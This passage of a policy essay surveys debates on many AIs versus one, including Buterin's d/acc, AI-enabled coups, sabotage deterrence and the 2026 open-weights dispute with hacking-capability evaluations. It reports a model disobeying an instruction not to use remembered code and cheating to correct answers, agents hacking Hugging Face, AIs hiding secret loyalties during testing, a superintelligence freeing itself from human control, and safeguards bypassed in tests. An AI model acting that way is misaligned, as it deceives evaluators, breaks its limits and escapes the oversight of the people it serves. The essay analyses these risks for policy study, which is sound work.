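| Cyber | hacking, theft, spam | hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs |
| Information | scams, falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets |

The cryptographic proofs let people show, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. Community Notes adds corrections to posts on the social network X when people across the political spectrum approve of them. Neither needs an official to decide whom to trust.

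In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) illustrated the biological part with a story set in 2042. A dangerous new virus appears, but buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus. About 60% of them follow simple advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when infected. The pandemic disappears within two months without an imposed lockdown.

As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut the infections they cause by 60%, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96. Each case now leads to less than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks. An attacker could still release the virus, but one release would no longer be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin's programme addresses the weakest point of the claim that many AIs would check one another,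 because it lets people survive failures that nobody prevented.

### His doubts about many AIs

Buterin was less confident that the AIs would stay in balance. Under the plan he called "polytheistic AI", many companies would develop many AIs so that none grew far stronger than the rest. He worried that this was "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He cited Ethereum, whose members try to keep any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share had fallen from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Buterin expected markets to do worse without such an effort, and thought that once AIs were stronger than humans, nobody could restore a lost balance.

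Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs could leave humans as pets. Buterin compared a superintelligence under human orders to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and a superintelligence might free itself just as easily. He therefore hoped that people would merge with AI, first through tools that keep a human involved at every step, later through brain-computer links, and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. He admitted that this could give powerful people further advantages.

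Buterin still took the public's fear of monopoly seriously. In polls on Twitter, he had asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone's AI delayed by ten years. Delay won all nine polls, seven by at least two to one. In *Import AI 351*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". Few respondents are likely to have been typical members of the public, but delay won whichever company, government or international body Buterin named as the monopolist.

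The critics Buterin found most persuasive argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there was no time to build four kinds of defence first, and people would have to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin accepted that he owed them an answer and proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AIs cause, starting with users and adding the companies that build or run AIs. He also suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI hacks and uses, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their equipment.

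If liability was not enough, Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off only a rival's chips.

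Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop the chips. If each body independently had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing in any week, the chips would have only a 21% chance of running for a full year without a stoppage. Erring toward stoppages may be right, but it would put heavy pressure on the three bodies to sign automatically. Buterin also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe and that governments would exempt their own forces from any safety rule, so his pause would have to cover militaries, the users least willing to accept it.

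### "Balance of Power"

In December 2025 Buterin returned to the subject in an essay, "Balance of Power". He observed that people fear big business, big government and the mob, yet need much of what each does. Large organisations used to be clumsy, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and competitors copied products. He thought automation was removing the clumsiness, while proprietary software let millions of people use a technology without being able to study or change it. Those in the lead could therefore keep growing faster than everyone else.

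His first remedy was to force knowledge to spread. Governments could ban contracts that keep employees from joining a competitor, and require common standards, as the European Union did for phone chargers. Programmers can use licences under which anyone who distributes a modified version of their software must share the code. He also suggested taxing products more the more proprietary they were, with no tax for a company that shared its technology.

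The second remedy was adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow. It means making a product that works with another company's product without that company's permission, such as cheap ink for its printers. A new app could let people stay on a social network but choose what they see. For AI, a similar tool might move a customer's records and working agents from one company's model to another's without the first company's consent.

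Both measures would narrow the gap between a leader and its competitors, but they would also bring more people closer to the most dangerous capabilities. Buterin relied on d/acc to make a world of many powers safe, so the defences would have to arrive before the knowledge spread or soon after. The measures could also be too slow, because engineers who change jobs carry knowledge to competitors over years, which doesn't help much if a lead becomes decisive within months. A government strong enough to force companies to share is itself one of the powers Buterin wanted to balance.

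Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon in 2026. Verdon heads the chip company Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, became the best-known voice of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, e/acc supporters argue for the fastest possible progress, while d/acc supporters want more care in order to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. The two men differed most clearly on timing. Buterin did not oppose human-level AI but thought it would be safer to reach it in eight years than in four, Coinlive reported. He argued that computing power alone could not speed up progress that involves people and respects their circumstances.

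Four more years would help d/acc a good deal, since filters, vaccines and secure software all take time. But making every developer wait would require a body with a lot of central power.

### Two fears that call for opposite policies

Buterin feared both central power and misaligned AI, two fears that lead to opposite policies. People who mainly fear a tyrant want more developers, open models and weak central control, while those who mainly fear a misaligned AI want fewer developers, closely guarded models and an authority able to stop everyone. Anyone with both fears has to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

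Defensive technology partly avoids the conflict. Clean air protects people from a virus whether a terrorist, a government or an AI made it, and secure computers are harder for anybody to take over. But these defences work best against particular attacks, and protect less well against a superintelligence that can look for an attack nobody prepared for, or against a government that already controls the police.

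Buterin had also been reassured that newer technology tends to solve the problems older technology caused, as happened with smog and acid rain. But those problems built up for years while people studied them, and nobody had to solve them on the first attempt, whereas people might get only one attempt with a misaligned superintelligence.

### One Western project or several

Policymakers faced the same conflict in practice when some Americans called for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, compared one project with several in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

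A merger would end racing among Western companies, but it might worsen the race with China if the Chinese government saw the project as a bid for dominance and responded with its own. Hadshar and Davidson thought the effect on security was also unclear. One project would have fewer sites to guard and more government help, but it might attract more determined spies sooner.

They were more confident that centralising would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor and would be close to the American government, and the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI. They therefore leaned very tentatively against a merger. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerged, for instance with better security and outside oversight, than to push for one project or several.

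The main counter-argument is that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) uses a similar image, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of building an AI that destroys civilisation, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A single merged project would be safer unless it were more than about 4.5 times as dangerous as each of the five.

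Like the multiplication claim in general, this holds only if one failure is enough and the projects do not share their causes of failure. It also requires several projects to finish. If the first superintelligence takes control of the world, or is safe and prevents anyone from building a dangerous one, there is only one draw, however many projects started. Extra competitors could still raise the 5% by making the winner hurry, but they wouldn't multiply it. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff would leave little time for a second draw. The draws argument is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow enough for several projects to succeed and attack is so easy that any one of them can ruin the rest.

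A Western merger would also not include the Chinese projects. If three of the five projects were Western, combining them would leave three projects in total and reduce the risk from 23% to 14%. That is a substantial gain, but there might be no gain at all if China responded by rushing.

### Coups that need few helpers

In their April 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups", Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined the opposite danger. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed help from many people, some of whom could resist. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials might leak the plan or go on strike. AI could do these people's work instead, leaving a small group with no need for their consent.

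The report describes three ways this might happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AIs loyal to the leader instead of to the law. Someone who helps build the AIs could give them a secret loyalty. The AIs might hide it during testing and pass it on when they help train later models. A few people could have exclusive access to AIs far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

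Having many AIs helps in some of these cases. If several independent institutions have access to equally capable systems, a plotter can't count on surprise or better planning, and auditors can use one developer's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. An army that buys from several suppliers would not lose all its machines to one dishonest engineer, but buying ten AI systems from one compromised supplier would give no such protection.

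Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted developers and governments to agree in advance on what AIs may do for their leaders, to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, and to have outsiders check that they do. They advised governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any such project secure against coups from the start. This exception matters because people who favour a single project think misalignment is such a risk.

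A simple model shows that whether having more AI projects is safer depends on which danger is larger. Suppose each project has some chance of building a misaligned AI, and one such AI is enough for disaster. Suppose also that each project's leaders have some chance of trying to seize power, but succeed only if the leaders of every project join in. All these events are independent, and the percentages are invented.

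| Risk for each project | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment 5%, power grab 20% | 24% | 13% | 15% | 23% | 40% |
| Misalignment 1%, power grab 20% | 21% | 6% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Misalignment 20%, power grab 5% | 24% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

The figures are the chance of either disaster. In the first two rows, two or three projects are safest. A second project greatly reduces the danger of a tyrant, but little of that danger remains after the third, while every further project adds to the danger of misalignment. In the last row, one project is safest. LeCun and Yudkowsky could both use this model and reach opposite conclusions, because they would start from very different percentages.

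The model assumes that the leaders of one project cannot seize power while another project resists, which favors plurality. If one company is far ahead, its leaders might be able to seize power alone, and the smaller projects would then offer no protection. Worse, if the lead changes hands several times, the leaders of each new front-runner get an opportunity, and the chances of a coup add up much as the chances of misalignment do.

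### States that threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper on deterrence, applies the idea of a balance to governments. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it, and either outcome would be a disaster for a power that had not acted.

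Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought states could already do much of this, and that a Western Manhattan Project would be an obvious target.

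This arrangement doesn't require AIs to check one another or to have good values. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of a pre-emptive attack on an AI project would prevent a race, whereas the Foresight Institute's authors had treated such an attack as one of the worst dangers of a race.

A state will hold back from the race only if sabotage is likely to work. Suppose it would gain 100 by winning, lose 50 if its rivals wrecked its project, and gain nothing if everybody held back. On average, it does better by racing if its rivals have less than a two-thirds chance of stopping it. If it expects the others to go ahead secretly, it might also lose 50 by holding back, and then only certain sabotage would deter it. Such fears would probably be common, since governments rarely trust one another about secret weapons.

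The rivals must also know when to strike. A state retaliates against a nuclear attack after it has happened, when nobody could miss it, but a state trying to prevent a superintelligence has to act before it exists, based on evidence of how close a project is. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. A state that misjudges the timing either starts an unnecessary conflict or waits until it may no longer be able to act.

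Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted few people to have the technology. They proposed keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard the materials for nuclear and biological weapons. Their plan combines a few rival powers at the top with strict limits on everyone else, roughly in line with the first two rows of the table, but it would do nothing to protect citizens from their own government.

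### A lead for the company people trust

By late 2026 the idea of a single leading project had returned, with a company in place of the government. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a strategy known as Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead over developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. This is a milder form of Bostrom's old proposal to create a good singleton before somebody creates a bad one.

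Buterin objected that the plan would breed mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety, because each would have to accept another as the winner. In an essay answering Scott Alexander that December, he argued that safety should not depend on one laboratory's decisive lead, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports. He preferred stronger defences held by many parties, wider access to open-weight models and international oversight. He also proposed splitting the weights of the most powerful models so that no holder could run them alone.

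Splitting the weights is the most interesting of these proposals because it separates the number of AIs from the number of people in control. The world could have a single very powerful model that no one could use unless several institutions agreed. That would guard against a tyrant without adding more systems that might be misaligned. It would not help if the model was misaligned and the institutions had all agreed to run it.

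Events that same week gave strong evidence for the value of a lead. Amazon, Apple, Google and other large companies, together with the American government, were urging everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some future AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. But a lead for that purpose needs to last only as long as the repairs take, while a company following Plan C would have to stay ahead until it had persuaded the whole world to stop.

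## The open-weights dispute of 2026

Buterin and his critics disagreed about how long a trusted company should stay ahead of everyone else. The answer depends partly on open-weight models, because once one matches a leading closed model, anyone with enough hardware can have the same abilities. In July 2026, American officials, chipmakers and AI companies began arguing publicly about whether to restrict such models.

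By 2026 the disagreement was several years old. Meta's Llama releases, which began in 2023, had made open weights a serious alternative to closed models. That year Elizabeth Seger and colleagues warned in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" that the risks of releasing the most capable models might come to outweigh the benefits. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the harm it adds to what anyone could already do with closed models or a search engine. The Longterm Wiki records that an American government report of July 2024 recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. The wiki also cites research in which as few as 200 training examples removed a model's safety training. Chinese companies then became the leading developers of open-weight models. DeepSeek released its R1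 model in January 2025, and *Red Lines* (2026), a report on national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems by June 2026.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On July 20 Axios also reported that American officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. According to PPC Land's summary of that report, the Commerce Department had thought about putting several Chinese laboratories on a list that would cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked every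 proposal, but some of them had since left, and Kimi had strengthened the case for restrictions.

### The letter of July 24

Four days later a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

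Counts of the signers differ because companies kept joining. The first version had 25, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 organisations and gave the date as July 24, but its list includes Google and OpenAI, so it must come from a later version. By August 2, Willison counted 235. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined.

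Most of the letter concerns economics. The signers argued that with open weights, a hospital or a start-up can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Many firms can offer and adapt the same model, which increases competition. Customers who run a model themselves also don't depend on one provider.

They began their argument about safety by conceding that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". Mark Waser had used nearly the same phrase in 2004 against Yudkowsky's plan for one Friendly AI. Competing closed models can substitute for one another, though, so the phrase best fits a customer who relies entirely on one of them.

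In June the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. One day after the restrictions, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model called GLM-5.2, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports. A government cannot as easily shut off an open model that customers run on their own computers.

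This is a good argument about supply, but it doesn't show that many AIs would keep one another in check. A downloaded model that keeps working does nothing to stop another model that misbehaves. An incident in July comes closer to showing this. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that questions about the attack triggered the closed models' security filters, so Hugging Face analysed it with an open model. Here an open model helped people respond to a failure by closed ones, although only after the break-in.

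The signers also compared open weights to open-source software, which improves because many programmers can inspect it. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and see a mistake as a programmer can with source code. Most users of open-source software also receive fixes through updates, which the developer of an open model cannot make users install.

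The signers also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Andreessen made the same argument in 2023 about good and bad people having the same tools, and it again rests on the assumption that equal tools give defenders an equal chance. Defenders could also use closed models, so the case for open ones is strongest for those whom closed providers turn away.

Finally, the signers asked policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. Open release can help new developers, who study and build on what others release, though it adds no new models by itself. The signers also defended distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets smaller developers catch up cheaply, but the new model may inherit the old one's mistakes, so a frontier with many developers could still have models that tend to fail together.

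### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little effect on this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

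Amodei also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he saw no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. He acknowledged that China would have to take part, and thought it might do so to prevent biological weapons, which threaten China too.

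The same tests would be harder for open models to pass. A company can submit a closed model with its filters and monitoring. Anyone testing an open model has to assume that some users will remove its safeguards, so two models with the same abilities could get different results. If the rule were binding, a developer whose model failed could not release the weights. Amodei's position is consistent, but it could amount to a ban on open release of the most capable models unless somebody finds safeguards that survive release. He mentioned promising research on training models in separable modules. Media Monitor reports that other researchers keep harmful material out of the training data or try to make models resistant to tampering, but that no current method withstands every attack.

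He agreed with much of the letter's economics but rejected two of its claims about safety, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wrote that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

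The example supports Amodei's argument, though the delay is not fixed. The first Covid vaccines were ready within a year, and most of the remaining time was spent manufacturing and distributing them. The air filters and early-warning systems in Buterin's d/acc programme would reduce the harm during that time, but only if people installed them before the attack. The signers had written about cyberattacks and did not discuss biology, so Amodei's example shows that their argument doesn't cover every danger, but it doesn't refute the argument for computer networks.

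### Who stood to gain

Both sides had a lot of money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever developed it, so cheap models are good for its business. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this kind of strategy "commoditizing a complement", or making one product cheap so that people buy more of another. Microsoft rents out computing power and gains in the same way. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that would rather not pay the prices of frontier models.

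Anthropic sells access to closed models at premium prices. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. His crackdown on distillation would also protect them by making Anthropic's models harder to imitate cheaply.

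Commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. Google and OpenAI also rely on closed models, yet both signed the letter. OpenAI still had reservations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17, about three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with hacking skills close to the best available.

Chinese companies had their own reasons for publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open releases attract investors, talented staff and customers abroad. A company short of chips also struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own chips. The American chip controls that Amodei wants to tighten may therefore be one reason so many Chinese models are open.

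In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained on July 28 that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. He had a point, since both camps were making testable claims about attackers and defenders.

### Measuring the lag

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. Its researchers gave all the models the same tests. For each open model, they looked for an earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases.

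The evaluation used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 needed only some technical background, and the hardest eight needed the skills of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

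AISI also tested how well the models could attack simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results may not apply to well-protected companies.

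AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It also found the open models much cheaper to run. One long run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

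The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on its own benchmarks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. So two government bodies agreed that the model lagged by about four months. CAISI soon found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

The lag in general ability has been similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on a general index.

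| Open model | Test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | general index | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general index | 130 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | general index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | general index | 175 days |

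Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed covers only hacking and is based on two recent models. The gap also depends on policy. Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips, so a successful crackdown on distillation would presumably widen the gap.

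All these figures compare public releases. A closed developer may have had a model for months before releasing it, in which case its staff would be further ahead than the table shows.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI described the lag as "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Astral Codex Ten extended this argument to AIs that might try to take over. If closed models were aligned and open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. The extended argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander pointed out that nobody yet knows how to align them.

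How much a lag helps depends on how long the defence takes and who can start early. Suppose attackers get a dangerous ability five months after the leading closed developer does. In the table, some defenders use the closed model from the first day, while others must wait for the open one.

| Time the defence takes | Months exposed, starting with the closed model | Months exposed, starting with the open model |
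|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 |
| 24 months | 19 | 24 |

A five-month lead gives defenders enough time for many software repairs if they are inside the programme. It helps much less with a defence that takes two years, so Amodei's biological example is a problem both for people who rely on a lead and for the signers of the letter.

Anthropic tried to use the lead in this way. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reports that the defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

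After a vulnerability is found, somebody must write a patch and users must install it. A published patch can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was and they can look for people who have not updated. The figure of 10,000 therefore shows that defenders used the head start, but it does not measure how much safer they were at the end of it.

Some defenders had no head start. The programmer antirez argued that people who maintain open-source software outside these restricted programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can train open models to find them. Z.ai made a similar case when it launched its next model in August. Baptista and Chen reported the company's view that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few firms with closed models shouldn't control them. This is the best argument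 for open models in computer security, but a closed developer could answer much of it by admitting more people to its programme.

Anthropic was also not the only developer at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was closed too, so this did not end the head start, but such a head start lasts only as long as every developer at the frontier protects its model. Suppose each has a 5% chance per month of releasing its weights or losing them to thieves, independently of the others. With one developer, the head start has a 77% chance of lasting five months. With three, the chance is 46%, and with five it is 28%.

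The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a conflict between two things that people in this dispute wanted. Having more developers at the frontier makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also shortens the time defenders can count on before somebody releases a model with a dangerous ability.

### GLM-5.3

AISI had warned that its July results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai provided evidence in August, when it presented GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a harder benchmark, in which models build working attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

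Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then let anyone download them. The company thus accepted that defenders should get a head start, but gave them a far shorter one than Anthropic did. The weights came out between four and five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, at the short end of AISI's range.

On September 29, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

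Outside tests matter here because Anthropic was assessing a cheaper competitor. Fasano and colleagues cited CAISI, which on September 17 had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. The security firm Irregular then tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring many dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that it still trailed the leading closed models.

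Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The training is part of the weights, but neither Irregular's results nor Anthropic's suggest it was much of an obstacle.

In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembering the original code helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, which is a reason to discount some of the scores. Closed models also draw on remembered code. When told not to output remembered code, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output it anyway and used it to reach the right answers. A defender who gave such a model access to important systems could not rely on it to respect restrictions.

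But the model could also find new flaws. The research group Epoch AI used it to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, without a click. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert described this test on October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He stressed that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the website, and that an attack needs several such steps to work.

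Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". After Lambert made his argument, there was a wave of announcements of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and thought "fine" had been the wrong word for an expensive period of forced repairs.

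His comparison leaves out the defenders' head start. They had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. If Mythos had been openly released in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had prepared in this way. GLM-5.3's mild first month therefore cannot show that an earlier release would have been equally mild. It also doesn't prove that Project Glasswing prevented a disaster, since attackers may need more than a month to make use of a new tool. Black October is just as hard to interpret, because a rise in announced vulnerabilities can mean that defenders are finding more of them, that attackers are, or both.

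### The models nobody has released

By November some people thought the dispute was about the wrong models. The LessWrong user danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that the greatest danger comes from AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. According to danielms, current open models are not capable enough to start this process, and the people who download them lack the computing power for it. The models inside the leading companies are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening. So danielms called on governments to stop frontier development, which would not require banning open weights.

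The employer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but METR's findings at Anthropic support the factual part, as do reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models much stronger than their public ones. However, the argument concerns loss of control, while most people who fear open models worry that criminals and terrorists will use them, and a model too weak to improve itself may still help somebody make a virus.

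If the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued, open models would catch up within months. Defenders would then have no better model than attackers, although they would also face fewer new dangers. After that, a halt would work only if it also bound the companies that had caught up, including those in China. Many employees of frontier companies wanted governments to prepare for such an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of July 28 that Amodei did sign, asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures on it.

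### China and the United States

China can stop its companies from publishing weights, but up to August it had not blocked the leading releases. In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for openness and the sharing of technology, but also for "security and controllability". Webster concluded a month later that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to restrictions, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more likely reason for restrictions. GLM-5.3 came out after he wrote this, so the authorities evidently accepted it too.

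The United States had revived a pre-release safety review of models through an executive order in June but had not banned open weights. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios in July that, instead of an outright ban, officials preferred slower methods such as rules on what agencies may buy and threats to put companies on the restricted list. By September the government was also promoting American open models through the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wanted it to go further and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met performance and safety standards. He argued that banning open models at home would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones, and that Washington and Beijing could agree on common rules more easily if both had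 open models to restrict.

On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open model, which was about three months behind its best Chinese rival on Raschka's measure. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

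## What experiments and incidents with many models show

The people who argued on the mailing lists had no advanced AIs to test, so they made up their probabilities. Researchers can now compare hundreds of language models. They have measured how often different models make the same mistake, and put models into simulated markets to see whether they compete. Unplanned evidence came in 2026, when several companies' models broke into real computer systems.

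### How often models make the same mistake

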